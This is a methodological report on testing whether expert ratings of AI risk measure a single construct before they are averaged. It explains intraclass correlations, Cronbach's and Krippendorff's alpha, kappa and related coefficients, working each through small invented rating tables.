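# Do expert ratings of AI risk measure one thing? Testing agreement before pooling

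## What averaging expert risk ratings assumes

Expert elicitation means asking specialists to judge quantities that nobody can measure directly. Research on AI risks relies heavily on it because many of the harms have not happened yet, or have happened too rarely for anyone to estimate a rate. Typically, experts score a list of risks on a short scale, and researchers publish the mean or median score for each risk. Combining judgements into one figure is called pooling. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) pooled the answers of 272 experts this way in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

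Suppose two panels score the same risk from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and both have a mean of 3. Everyone in the first panel chose 3, while half of the second chose 1 and half chose 5, so the second panel's mean matches nobody's opinion. The median, by the usual convention, is also 3 in both panels. But the variance is 0 in the first panel and 4 in the second, which is the maximum on a five-point scale and twice what random answering would produce. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, warns that a mean may mislead when consensus is this low.

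The panel may be divided because its two halves read the question differently, because one half gives every risk a high score, or because they all understood the question the same way but hold opposite views about the risk. Scores for a single risk cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the tests need the same people to score several risks.

### The rating matrix and the basic model

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, starts from a table of scores called a rating matrix, with one row per expert and one column per risk. Here is an invented example.

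| | Risk 1 | Risk 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The quantity behind the scores, in this case severity, is the construct. Nobody observes it; there are only the scores, and some account of how the one produces the other. The simplest useful account is

$$X_{ij} = a_i + w_i T_j + e_{ij}$$

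or in words: the rating of risk *j* by expert *i* equals the offset of *i*, plus the weight of *i* times the true level of *j*, plus error. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, set out this equation for psychological tests, where each test item has its own offset and weight and each person taking the test has a true level. For expert ratings the table turns on its side. Experts take the place of the items, and risks take the place of the people. One practical consequence is that the "sample" behind a correlation between two experts is the number of risks they both scored, perhaps two dozen, however large the panel.

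The offset is an expert's tendency to rate everything higher or lower than colleagues do. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), for example, four raters scored how chatbots behaved over 449 model-days. On the main scale, one rater averaged 2.47, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Those three agreed closely with one another (0.91 to 0.95 on a measure that corrects for chance) but much less closely with the fourth (about 0.69). The researchers took medians, which limit the effect of one severe rater in four but would not do the same for two.

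An expert's weight is how much their scores change when the true level changes. When an expert with a weight of 1 raises their score by one point, an expert with a weight of 2 raises theirs by two. An expert with a weight of zero gives every risk about the same score regardless of its severity. An expert with a negative weight ranks the risks in reverse, as Expert C does relative to A and B.

The true level, *T*, is the easiest term in the equation to misread. It is whatever the experts' scores have in common, which may not be the actual danger. If every panellist has accepted the same exaggerated story about a risk, *T* includes the exaggeration. Widaman and Revelle argue more generally that how well such a statistical quantity matches the theoretical construct is always open to debate.

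Error covers everything left over, including slips, haste, an odd reading of one item and private knowledge about one risk. The standard assumptions are that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true level and to one another. Independence between experts' errors is hard to meet when they read the same papers and go to the same workshops. More elaborate models also let the amount of error vary from rater to rater. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), for instance, estimates each rater's consistency, weight and response style together.

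Averaging the equation over the whole panel shows what a published mean contains:

$$\bar{X}_j = \bar{a} + \bar{w}\,T_j + \bar{e}_j$$

If every expert scores every risk, the average offset shifts every mean by the same amount. The ranking is therefore unaffected, even if the offsets make a figure such as "3.4 out of 5" hard to interpret. The average weight is a more serious problem because it scales the differences between risks. In the invented table, the weights are 1, 1 and −1, which average one third, so the means rise by only a third of a point from one risk to the next, while A's and B's ratings rise by a full point. A reader of the bottom row would conclude that the panel sees four risks of roughly similar severity, although no member of the panel rates them that way.

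Psychometricians have names for stricter and looser versions of the model. Ratings are strictly parallel if all experts share the same offset, the same weight and the same amount of error, so that any expert could replace any other. They are strictly tau-equivalent if offsets and weights match but the amount of error differs between experts. The loosest version, called congeneric, assumes only that all the scores reflect a single true level, and lets offsets, weights and amounts of error vary.

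### Agreement, consistency, reliability and validity

Experts A and B never give a risk the same score, but they put the risks in the same order with the same gaps, so they have perfect consistency and no absolute agreement. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, argues that treating the two as one concept is imprecise at best, because they justify different ways of summarising scores. Scores from judges who agree absolutely are interchangeable and can be averaged directly, but if judges are only consistent, researchers must first correct for differences in severity, for instance by adding two points to the scores of a judge who always marks two points low. This correction doesn't remove differences in weight. It also assumes that the judges differ only in how they use the scale, which is far from obvious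 for AI risk, because an expert who scores everything high may believe that everything is dangerous.

Whether ratings need consistency or absolute agreement depends on how they will be used. A funder who wants to know which of 20 risks to study first needs consistency. A regulator with a rule that applies to any risk rated above 4 needs absolute agreement, because a one-point offset can change which risks the rule covers.

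Reliability is the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true levels}}{\text{variance of true levels} + \text{variance of error}}$$

Some papers, including *Mixture polarization in inter-rater agreement analysis* (2023), use "reliability" for what this report calls consistency. If the things rated hardly differ, the numerator of the reliability formula is close to zero, and reliability is low however closely the raters agree. In the study of chatbots and delusions, the reliability coefficient was nominally negative for four models that never left the lowest stage of the main scale, even though the raters agreed most on these models. The same could happen with a panel that scores ten risks, all of them grave. Reliability therefore depends on the panel, the list and the occasion, so a good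 figure from one study does not carry over to the next.

Validity, meaning whether the scores reflect the construct they are supposed to reflect, is a separate matter. A panel can agree exactly and still be wrong. The ratings alone cannot rule this out, because an error shared by every expert produces the same agreement as shared knowledge.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Reports of expert surveys often give one coefficient as evidence of several things. It helps to check separately whether the experts understood the question the same way, whether their answers reflect a single construct, and whether the average is precise enough to use.

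Evidence of how experts understand a question comes mostly from their words, either spoken as they think aloud while answering or written to explain their scores. When Saeri and colleagues asked who should address risks to the welfare of AI systems, the written comments showed that some experts were thinking of harm to the AI systems and others of harm to humans. The scores alone might never have revealed this, because two experts can give the same score while interpreting the question differently. Stemler treats exact agreement on how to use a scale as a sign that judges interpret the construct the same way, but on a five-point scale this is fairly weak evidence because many matches will occur by chance.

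Experts may also understand a question and still use different constructs to answer it. *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1985 study by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, in which groups of laypeople and one group of risk-assessment experts judged how risky 30 hazards were. Two factors, how much dread a hazard evoked and how unknown it was, accounted for roughly 50 to 61% of the variance in the lay groups' judgements. For the experts the figure was about 4%, and their judgements followed expected deaths more closely. An average of the two groups' ratings would partly reflect dread and partly reflect expected deaths. A panel on AI risk that mixes security engineers, lawyers and ethicists could have the same problem even if every member understood the question.

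Psychometricians disagree about how much this matters for the average, though their debate is about test items. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, argue that summing scores is a statistical model, not "a model-free arithmetic calculation", and so needs the same justification as any other model. Widaman and Revelle disagree that using a sum implies a highly constrained model. They consider a single score justified if the congeneric model fits, but say it may misrepresent the data if two or more factors are needed. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, go further. They accept that the fit of a one-factor model can support the interpretation of a score, but argue that the score can be useful without it, because its value ultimately lies in what it helps to predict.

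That last defence works well for something like an arithmetic test, where a school can check whether the total score predicts later results. It works less well for severity ratings of a harm that has not occurred, because there are no outcomes yet to check them against. The case for averaging those ratings depends much more on how the average is interpreted, and so on the assumption that the ratings measure a single construct.

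Precision is the easiest of the three to calculate and to over-interpret. If errors are independent, the uncertainty in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of experts. If the divided panel from the start of this section had 100 members, the standard deviation would be 2, the standard error 0.2, and a 95% interval for the mean would run from about 2.6 to 3.4. That estimate is fairly precise, but none of the 100 experts holds the position it describes. Conversely, five experts may share one construct and read the question the same way, yet be too few, and their ratings too noisy, to show whether one risk is worse than another.

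### Two directions through the same table

An analyst can correlate experts' ratings across risks to see whether the experts view the risks alike. Correlating the risks across experts instead shows whether someone who scores one risk high tends to score the others high too, as would happen if a single attitude, such as general worry about AI, shaped all the answers.

If every expert in the basic model has a weight of 1 and errors are independent, the covariance between two experts, taken across risks, equals the variance of the true levels. The offsets drop out because adding a constant to all of one expert's ratings does not change the covariance. The covariance between two risks, taken across experts, equals the variance of the offsets, and the true levels drop out for the same reason.

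So the same coefficient can support opposite conclusions. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of the consistency of a sum or average, is high on the rows when experts order and space the risks alike. On the columns, it is high when some experts are consistently more alarmed than others, which is a form of disagreement. If a paper reports an alpha of 0.95 for "the risk scale" without saying whether it was computed on the rows or the columns, readers can't tell which of these it reflects.

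General attitudes of this kind do appear in surveys of the public. Hohl and Gaskell (2008), in *European Public Perceptions of Food Risk*, analysed a survey covering 25 European countries and attributed part of the variation in worry about food to a generalised sensitivity to risk. Whether AI experts have a similar sensitivity needs to be tested.

Older research on risk perception shows how much a correlation can depend on whether we compare hazards or participants, though its data had an extra layer because each participant rated each hazard on several attributes. When Slovic and colleagues averaged ratings over participants and compared hazards, dread and riskiness correlated at 0.68. When they compared participants instead, one hazard at a time, the correlation averaged 0.19. Hazards that people dread more tend to be the ones they rate as riskier, but a person who dreads a given hazard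 more than others do is only slightly more likely to rate it as riskier than they do.

Willis and colleagues pointed out that two things had changed at once: the ratings were no longer averages, and the comparison had moved from hazards to people. Some researchers had attributed the whole drop to the first change. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, separated the two effects using data from Santiago, Chile, and found that each change weakened the relationships by about the same amount. Correlations computed from panel means therefore tend to make relationships look stronger than they are in individual judgements.

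### Severity, probability and value

In the model, *T* must also stand for something, and this depends on what the panel was asked. "How severe is this risk, from 1 to 5?" asks for a severity rating. "What is the probability that an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $100 billion in damage before 2031?" asks for the probability of a defined event. "How responsible should developers be for preventing it?" asks for a value judgement. Answers to all three can be recorded as numbers and averaged.

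Only the probability can later be scored against an outcome. In 2031 the attack will have happened or not, and each forecast can be scored with a rule such as the squared gap between forecast and result. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if there was no attack and 0.64 if there was. Over enough questions, such scores separate good forecasters from bad ones. A good record can then justify trust in pooled forecasts, even if the forecasters reasoned from quite different constructs.

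Unlike a forecast, a severity rating has no date on which it can be checked against what happened. Tying the levels to deaths or dollars brings it closer to a forecast, but a plain "4" can't turn out to be false, so the case for trusting it depends more on whether experts agree. For value judgements, there may not be a true level at all. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks as largely empirical and disagreement about who is responsible as largely normative, so better data might settle the first but would not settle the second. An average of answers about responsibility is closer to the result of a vote, so readers first need to know who was surveyed.

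## What the reliability coefficients calculate

Because no outcome can confirm a severity rating, researchers usually support one with a reliability coefficient, a number calculated from the rating matrix. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, applied six versions of one such coefficient to the same small table of four judges' scores for six targets and got results from 0.17 to 0.91. All six calculations were correct, but they suit different study designs and uses of the scores, so a reported reliability of 0.91 means little unless we know which version was used.

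The invented panel below is small enough to check by hand.

| | Risk 1 | Risk 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.50 |
| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.50 |
| Expert C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.50 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 2.83 |

B scores every risk one point higher than A does. C has the same average as A but puts Risks 2 and 3 in the opposite order.

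### Splitting the variance of the ratings

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) starts from the basic model with every expert's weight set to 1:

$$X_{ij} = \mu + a_i + t_j + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, *t* is how far risk *j* lies above or below it, and *a* and *e* are the expert's offset and the error, as before. If these parts vary independently, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_X = \sigma^2_{risk} + \sigma^2_{expert} + \sigma^2_{error}$$

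The ICC is the correlation between two experts' scores for the same risk. As the previous section showed, the covariance between such scores is the variance of the risks, so dividing it by the variance of a single score gives

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{risk}}{\sigma^2_{risk} + \sigma^2_{expert} + \sigma^2_{error}}$$

This has the same form as the reliability ratio in the previous section, with the experts' offsets counted as part of the error.

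Analysts can't observe these variances, so they estimate them from mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom. For the risks, they subtract the overall mean from each risk's mean, square the differences, add up the four squares and multiply by the number of experts. That gives 13.667, and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of risks) gives a mean square of 4.556. The same steps for the experts' means give a mean square of 1.333. Error is the variation that neither set of means accounts for.

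| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 13.667 | 3 | 4.556 | 3 × risk variance + error variance |
| Experts | 2.667 | 2 | 1.333 | 4 × expert variance + error variance |
| Error | 1.333 | 6 | 0.222 | error variance |

The mean square for risks contains some error because each risk's mean comes from only three scores, so the means would differ a little even if all four risks were equally severe. It contains no expert variance because, in a complete table, each expert's offset shifts all the risk means equally.

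The error variance is 0.222, so the expert variance is (1.333 − 0.222)/4 = 0.278 and the risk variance is (4.556 − 0.222)/3 = 1.444. The ICC is therefore 1.444/1.944, or 0.74.

All the error in this table comes from C's reversal of Risks 2 and 3. With only one score per expert per risk, we can't tell whether C made a mistake or knows something about Risk 2 that A and B don't. To tell, we would need experts to rate the same risks more than once. Differences in weight also count as error in an ICC, so "error" includes much that an expert might want to defend.

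### Six forms of the intraclass correlation

Shrout and Fleiss labelled their six forms with two symbols. The first is 1, 2 or 3 and gives the statistical model. The second is 1 if the coefficient describes a single rater and *k* if it describes the average of *k* raters. The example gives these values:

| Model | Counted as error | One expert | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one-way | Offsets and residual, mixed together | 0.73 | 0.89 |
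| 2: two-way, random experts | Offsets and residual, estimated separately | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 3: two-way, fixed experts | Residual only | 0.87 | 0.95 |

A one-way model is for studies in which a different set of experts rates each risk. In such studies, we can't tell whether a high score reflects a severe risk or experts who tend to score high, so the model combines the experts' offsets and the residual into a single term. When the same experts rate every risk, as here, a two-way model is the right choice, and a one-way model tends to underestimate reliability. The difference is tiny in this example but was large in the table of four judges, where the one-way model gave 0.17 for a single judge and ICC(2,1) gave 0.29.

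ICC(3,1) leaves the expert variance out of the denominator, so the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 1.444/(1.444 + 0.222) = 0.87. The rise is entirely due to B, because A and C have the same mean and only B's extra point makes the experts' means differ. ICC(2,1) therefore measures absolute agreement, and ICC(3,1) measures consistency.

The manual for *icc*, a command in the statistics program Stata, gives an example using the IQ scores of ten adopted children and their biological mothers. It has three versions of the data, which differ only in how far the children's average is above the mothers'. The consistency coefficient is 0.71 in all three, but the agreement coefficient falls from 0.72 when the gap is 3 points to 0.62 when it is 9 and 0.49 when it is 15.

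Shrout and Fleiss tied agreement to random raters (a sample from a larger population) and consistency to fixed raters (the only raters of interest). McGraw and Wong's *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (1996) separated the two choices, which gave ten forms. In their notation, ICC(A,1) is agreement for one rater and ICC(C,1) is consistency for one rater, and either can be used with random or fixed raters. The ten forms need only six formulas because treating the experts as random or fixed changes a coefficient's interpretation but not its value.

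Raters on AI risk panels are usually better described as random than as fixed. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022), in *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed, because other people could nearly always have done the rating. They apply this even to the US Supreme Court, whose members change slowly. Recruiting whoever was available produces a convenience sample, not a fixed set of raters, and the model can't correct for that. A panel recruited through its organisers' contacts is a convenience sample of the field, so a high ICC is limited evidence about the experts who weren't invited.

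Researchers once disagreed about whether consistency between raters was enough. In 1976 the statistician J. J. Bartko argued that only agreement should be called rater reliability. Shrout and Fleiss called this restriction unwarranted and potentially misleading. If the same judges rate everything and researchers then correlate the mean ratings with another variable, the judges' offsets don't affect the correlation. A coefficient that counts offsets as error therefore understates how dependable the ratings are for that purpose. The same is true when researchers rank risks by panel mean.

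Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend the more mechanical approach of calculating all three single-rater forms and comparing them. If the forms nearly match, the raters have no systematic offsets worth worrying about. If consistency is higher than agreement, the raters do have such offsets, and the paper should report both coefficients. An F-test can check for offsets by dividing the mean square for experts by the mean square for error. In the example, that is 1.333/0.222 = 6.0, and a ratio this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the experts had no real offsets. Comparing all three forms seems the best default for expert surveys, since the people who run them rarely know whether readers will use the means as a ranking or as levels.

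When the level of a rating matters, an error estimate in scale points may be more useful than any coefficient, as Ten Hove and colleagues suggest. For an average of three experts, the error variance including offsets is (0.278 + 0.222)/3 = 0.167, so the standard error is about 0.41 of a point. Risk 4 has a mean of 4.33, so a rule that applied to every risk rated above 4 would cover it by a margin of 0.33, which is less than one standard error even though ICC(2,*k*) is 0.90.

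### Cronbach's alpha and the effect of averaging

ICC(3,*k*) is the same number as Cronbach's alpha, which many survey papers report without mentioning ICCs. With experts in the place of test items, the formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_{total}^2}\right)$$

where the numerator adds up the variances of the individual experts' scores, and the denominator is the variance of the risks' total scores. Each expert in the example has a variance of 1.667, so the sum is 5. The totals for the four risks are 4, 8, 9 and 13, with a variance of 13.667. So alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 5/13.667) = 0.95.

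The match is not a coincidence. The variance of the totals is always *k* times the mean square for risks (3 × 4.556 = 13.667), and the experts' variances always add up to the mean square for risks plus *k* − 1 times the mean square for error (4.556 + 2 × 0.222 = 5). Substituting both into the formula and cancelling leaves

$$\alpha = \frac{MS_{risk} - MS_{error}}{MS_{risk}} = \text{ICC}(3,k)$$

A constant offset between raters therefore does not affect alpha. If B had scored every risk three points higher than A, on a scale long enough to allow it, alpha would still be 0.95.

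Cronbach (1951), in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, showed that alpha is the mean of the coefficients from every possible way of splitting a test into halves. It also estimates the correlation between two random samples of items from the same universe. For experts, this means that if someone recruited a second panel of three from the same pool, the two panels' mean ratings should correlate at about 0.95 across risks. (Whether a high alpha shows that the experts are rating one construct is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

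Shrout and Fleiss warn that ICC(3,*k*), which treats the experts as fixed, is appropriate only if experts and risks do not interact, meaning that no expert has a distinctive view of a particular risk. That is hard to believe of AI specialists. Treating the experts as random avoids this assumption and gives the same 0.95.

Averages are more reliable than single ratings because, when errors are independent, averaging *m* ratings divides the error variance by *m* and leaves the risk variance alone. The Spearman–Brown formula expresses this in terms of *r*, the reliability of one rater:

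$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Put in 0.87 and three experts and the result is 0.95; put in 0.74 and it is 0.90. The formula also works in reverse, to find how many raters a study needs:

$$m = \frac{r_m(1-r)}{r(1-r_m)}$$

In Stata's example, the reliability of one judge is 0.17, and it would take 44 such judges to reach 0.90. An estimate of *r* from a small pilot study can be far from the true value, so Shrout and Fleiss advise planning with the lower end of its confidence interval.

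With a large panel, the average rating can be highly reliable even when any two experts' ratings barely resemble each other. If one expert's reliability is 0.10, the average of ten has a reliability of 0.53 and the average of 100 has 0.92. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The researcher correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the mean ratings, but then drew conclusions about how single observers perceive warmth. The reliability for a single observer, which she did not report, was below 0.30. Readers could easily make the same mistake with a survey of AI experts. A reliability of 0.92 for the mean of 100 experts is evidence that a similar panel would give a similar ranking, but readers could take it to mean that the experts agree with each other.

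Both the ICC and the Spearman–Brown formula rely on experts rating independently. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that once raters have discussed their scores and resolved their disagreements, the coefficient no longer measures reliability. The same caution applies to the later rounds of a Delphi study, in which experts see the group's anonymous results before revising their answers. Agreement will probably rise between rounds, but the formulas don't measure how much of the rise comes from experts copying the group.

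### Other ways to count disagreement

Papers on expert judgement also report several coefficients outside the ICC family. The table shows the value of each for the same three experts' ratings.

| Coefficient | Value | What counts as disagreement | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean inter-rater correlation | 0.87 | Departure from a straight-line relationship | Numerical scores |
| Kendall's W | 0.91 | Different rank orders | Rankings, or scores with few ties |
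| Weighted kappa, averaged over pairs | 0.70 | Gaps between two experts' scores | Two raters, ordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.69 | Gaps between any scores for the same risk | Any number of raters, most types of scale |
| r_wg, averaged over risks | 0.75 | Spread of the scores for one risk | A short scale, even with only one risk |

The mean inter-rater correlation is the average of the ordinary correlations between pairs of experts. A and B correlate perfectly, and C correlates with each of them at 0.80, so the average is 0.87. This equals ICC(3,1) because the three experts' scores have the same variance. The two coefficients differ when the variances differ. If one expert scores three risks 1, 3 and 5 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, their correlation is 1 but ICC(3,1) is 0.80, because the first expert's gaps between risks are twice as wide.

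Kendall's W discards the scores and keeps only the order. Each expert's ratings become ranks, and the ranks for each risk are added up, which gives 3, 7, 8 and 12 in the example. W compares the spread of these sums with the widest spread possible, which occurs when all experts give the same ranking:

$$W = \frac{12S}{k^2(n^3-n)} = \frac{12 \times 41}{9 \times 60} = 0.91$$

where *S* is the sum of squared deviations of the rank sums from their mean, *k* the number of experts and *n* the number of risks. W can't be negative, and for random rankings its expected value is 1/*k*, not zero. A W of 0.33 from three experts is therefore what we would expect if they had ranked the risks by drawing lots. Ties are another difficulty. An expert who scores two dozen risks on a five-point scale must give many of them the same score, and the formula then needs a correction.

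Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters choose the same category with how often they would do so by chance. It was designed for categories with no order, such as types of harm, and can be badly misleading on a severity scale. A and B never give the same score, so their kappa is −0.23, worse than chance, even though one is always a point above the other. Weighted kappa addresses this by penalizing larger gaps more, usually by the square of the gap. The mean squared gap between A and B is 1. If we paired their scores at random, it would be 3.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71.

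Kappa calculates the gap expected by chance from each rater's own distribution of scores. B's offset makes A's and B's distributions differ, which raises the expected gap from 2.5 to 3.5. This increase partly cancels the reduction in kappa that the offset causes. Without the increase, kappa would have been 0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha avoids this by pooling everyone's scores before working out what chance would produce:

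$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average squared gap between two scores for the same risk, which is 1.0 in the example. *D*ₑ is the average squared gap between any two of the 12 scores in the table, which is 3.21. These give a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, a little below the one-way ICC of 0.73. The two are close because neither calculation uses information about which expert gave which score, so an offset between experts counts fully as disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha and Cronbach's alpha measure different things despite the shared name, and on this table they are 0.69 and 0.95.

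Analysts can replace the squared gaps in Krippendorff's alpha with another difference function to match the scale. If we treated the five scores as unordered labels, alpha would fall to 0.12, so a paper that reports alpha should name the function. Alpha can also be calculated when some scores are missing, which is a large part of its appeal for expert surveys.

The within-group index, r_wg, is the only one of these coefficients that works on a single risk. It compares the variance of the experts' scores with the variance that random answering would produce, which is 2 on a five-point scale if every answer is equally likely:

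$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{2}$$

Risks 1, 2 and 4 each have a variance of one third and an r_wg of 0.83. On Risk 3, which C scored much lower than B, the variance is 1 and r_wg is 0.50. For the previous section's panel split between 1 and 5, r_wg is −1. Calculating r_wg for each risk is useful because a good overall coefficient can hide disagreement about one of them. Its weakness is that it depends on the benchmark chosen for random answering. People often avoid the ends of a scale, and if random answering meant choosing 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, its variance would be 0.67 and the r_wg for Risk 1 would fall from 0.83 to 0.50.

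### What happens when the risks hardly differ

Every coefficient in this section except r_wg compares disagreement with differences between risks, or with chance gaps that depend on those differences. Like the reliability ratio, they therefore fall when the risks are all about equally severe. Consider three other experts and four grave risks:

| | Risk 1 | Risk 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
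| Expert D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert E | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Expert F | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

No two scores for the same risk differ by more than a point. Pairs of experts give identical scores half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for A, B and C. But ICC(3,1) is −0.33 and Krippendorff's alpha is −0.22. r_wg is 1.00 for the first risk and 0.83 for the others.

Adding a fifth, trivial risk that all three experts score 1 raises ICC(3,1) from −0.33 to 0.89. The experts' scores for the four grave risks are unchanged, and they distinguish those risks no better than before. A survey can therefore produce a high coefficient by padding its list with minor harms that nobody would argue about.

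A low value correctly indicates that the ratings from D, E and F cannot rank the four grave risks. It doesn't show that the three raters disagree about how grave the risks are, and some decisions depend only on whether they do. Reporting the variance components along with the coefficient, as Ten Hove and colleagues recommend, lets readers see whether a low value comes from large errors or from small differences between risks.

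Scores can also bunch together because a rater fails to notice real differences. *How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic methods of grading AI-written reports on mathematical modelling problems with the judgements of human experts. ICC(2,1) was 0.012 for a method that applied the same general criteria to every problem and 0.673 for one with criteria specific to each problem. The first method's scores mostly lay between about 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10, although the reports differed and some had clear faults. But ICC(2,1) also falls when a grader is consistently more generous than the experts, and a consistency coefficient would have shown how much of the first method's low score was due to that.

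### Where "good" and "excellent" come from

Liu and colleagues also graded the reports stage by stage and described the median ICCs as above "commonly accepted thresholds for good reliability". There are several sets of such thresholds. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, call values below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. They credit these bands to a textbook by Portney and Watkins and state that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. Domenic Cicchetti's 1994 guidelines set lower thresholds, with "good" starting at 0.60 and "excellent" at 0.75. The 0.673 for the problem-specific grading method and the 0.74 for experts A, B and C are therefore moderate by Koo and Li's bands and good by Cicchetti's. For Krippendorff's alpha, the convention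 is to rely on data above 0.80, draw tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data below 0.667.

The 0.5 boundary has the clearest meaning because it is where unwanted variance equals the variance of interest, as Liljequist and colleagues note. The other boundaries are conventions, mostly from clinical and behavioural research, and nobody derived them from the consequences of misjudging a risk.

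Papers that use Koo and Li's labels often leave out the two conditions attached to them. The study should have at least 30 varied subjects and three raters, so a list of two dozen risks is too short. The labels should also be applied to the confidence interval, not to the estimate. For A, B and C, the 95% interval around the ICC(3,1) of 0.87 runs from 0.41 to 0.99, which is anywhere from poor to excellent by Koo and Li's bands.

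## Why a high coefficient does not prove a single construct

A panel can meet all of these thresholds, with a narrow confidence interval, even when its members are judging two unrelated things. Cronbach's alpha can't show this because it averages the covariances between experts' ratings, and very different panels can have the same average.

### What alpha assumes

Alpha equals the reliability of a panel's average only if all the experts respond to one true level with equal weights and their errors are unrelated. The experts may still differ in how high they rate overall and in how much error their ratings contain. Psychometricians call this condition essential tau-equivalence. Every pair of experts then has the same covariance, so alpha loses no information by using the average covariance. But alpha can be computed whether or not the condition holds, and its value alone can't show whether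 it does.

Sijtsma (2009), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*, built three tests of six items each. In the first, every pair of items correlated at 0.16. The second had two unrelated groups of three items, correlated at 0.40 within each group. The third had three unrelated pairs of items, correlated at 0.80 within each pair. Alpha was 0.533 for all three.

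A low alpha does not rule out a single construct either. In seven other tests, each with a single factor, Sijtsma lowered the correlation between items from 0.60 to 0.04, and alpha fell from 0.90 to 0.20. Alpha fell because the items measured that factor with more noise. A panel with an alpha of 0.20 may therefore be rating one construct very imprecisely.

Hattie's *Methodology Review* (1985) describes an older counterexample that Green, Lissitz and Mulaik published in 1977. Their ten test items drew on five unrelated factors, and each item used a different pair of them. An equivalent panel would have ten experts and five unrelated considerations, such as the number of deaths or whether the harm can be undone, with each expert attending to a different pair. Ratings from two experts who share a consideration would correlate at 0.45, and ratings from the 15 pairs of experts (out of 45) who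 share none would correlate at zero. The mean correlation would be 0.30 and alpha would be 0.81, even though each consideration matters to only four of the ten experts.

### The effect of panel size

If every expert's ratings have the same variance, alpha depends only on the number of experts and the mean correlation between their ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives alpha, with that mean correlation as the reliability of one expert.

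| Mean correlation | 10 experts | 50 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If each pair of experts' ratings correlates at 0.2, one expert's ratings account for only 4% of the variance in another's, yet the ratings of 100 such experts have an alpha of 0.96.

Cortina (1993) complained in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?* that researchers treated any alpha above 0.70 as adequate without considering the number of items. An alpha of 0.80 requires a mean correlation between items of 0.57 with three items but only 0.28 with ten. With 100 experts as the items, 0.04 is enough. Cortina also noted that many scales in applied research had fewer than 19 items. Expert panels can be several times larger, so experience with those scales is a poor guide to what counts as a high alpha for a panel.

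A long scale can also have a high alpha when its items measure unrelated things. Cortina calculated an alpha of 0.85 for 18 items in two unrelated sets, with correlations of 0.50 within each set. With three unrelated sets and correlations of 0.70 within each, alpha was 0.84.

### Two camps with a high alpha

Suppose 30 experts form two camps of 15. Ratings from experts in the same camp correlate at 0.5, and ratings from experts in different camps don't correlate. Of the 435 pairs of experts, 210 are in the same camp and 225 are not, so the mean correlation is 0.24 and alpha is 0.91. A later section covers the actual divisions among AI experts.

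The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix provide different information from the coefficient. After each expert's ratings are scaled to have a variance of 1, they can be combined into a weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance across risks that such a sum can have. The second is the largest variance possible for a sum that is uncorrelated with the first one, and each later eigenvalue is the largest variance possible for a sum that is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to the number of experts. If 30 experts gave identical ratings, the first eigenvalue would be 30 and the rest zero. If no two experts' ratings were correlated, all 30 eigenvalues would be 1.

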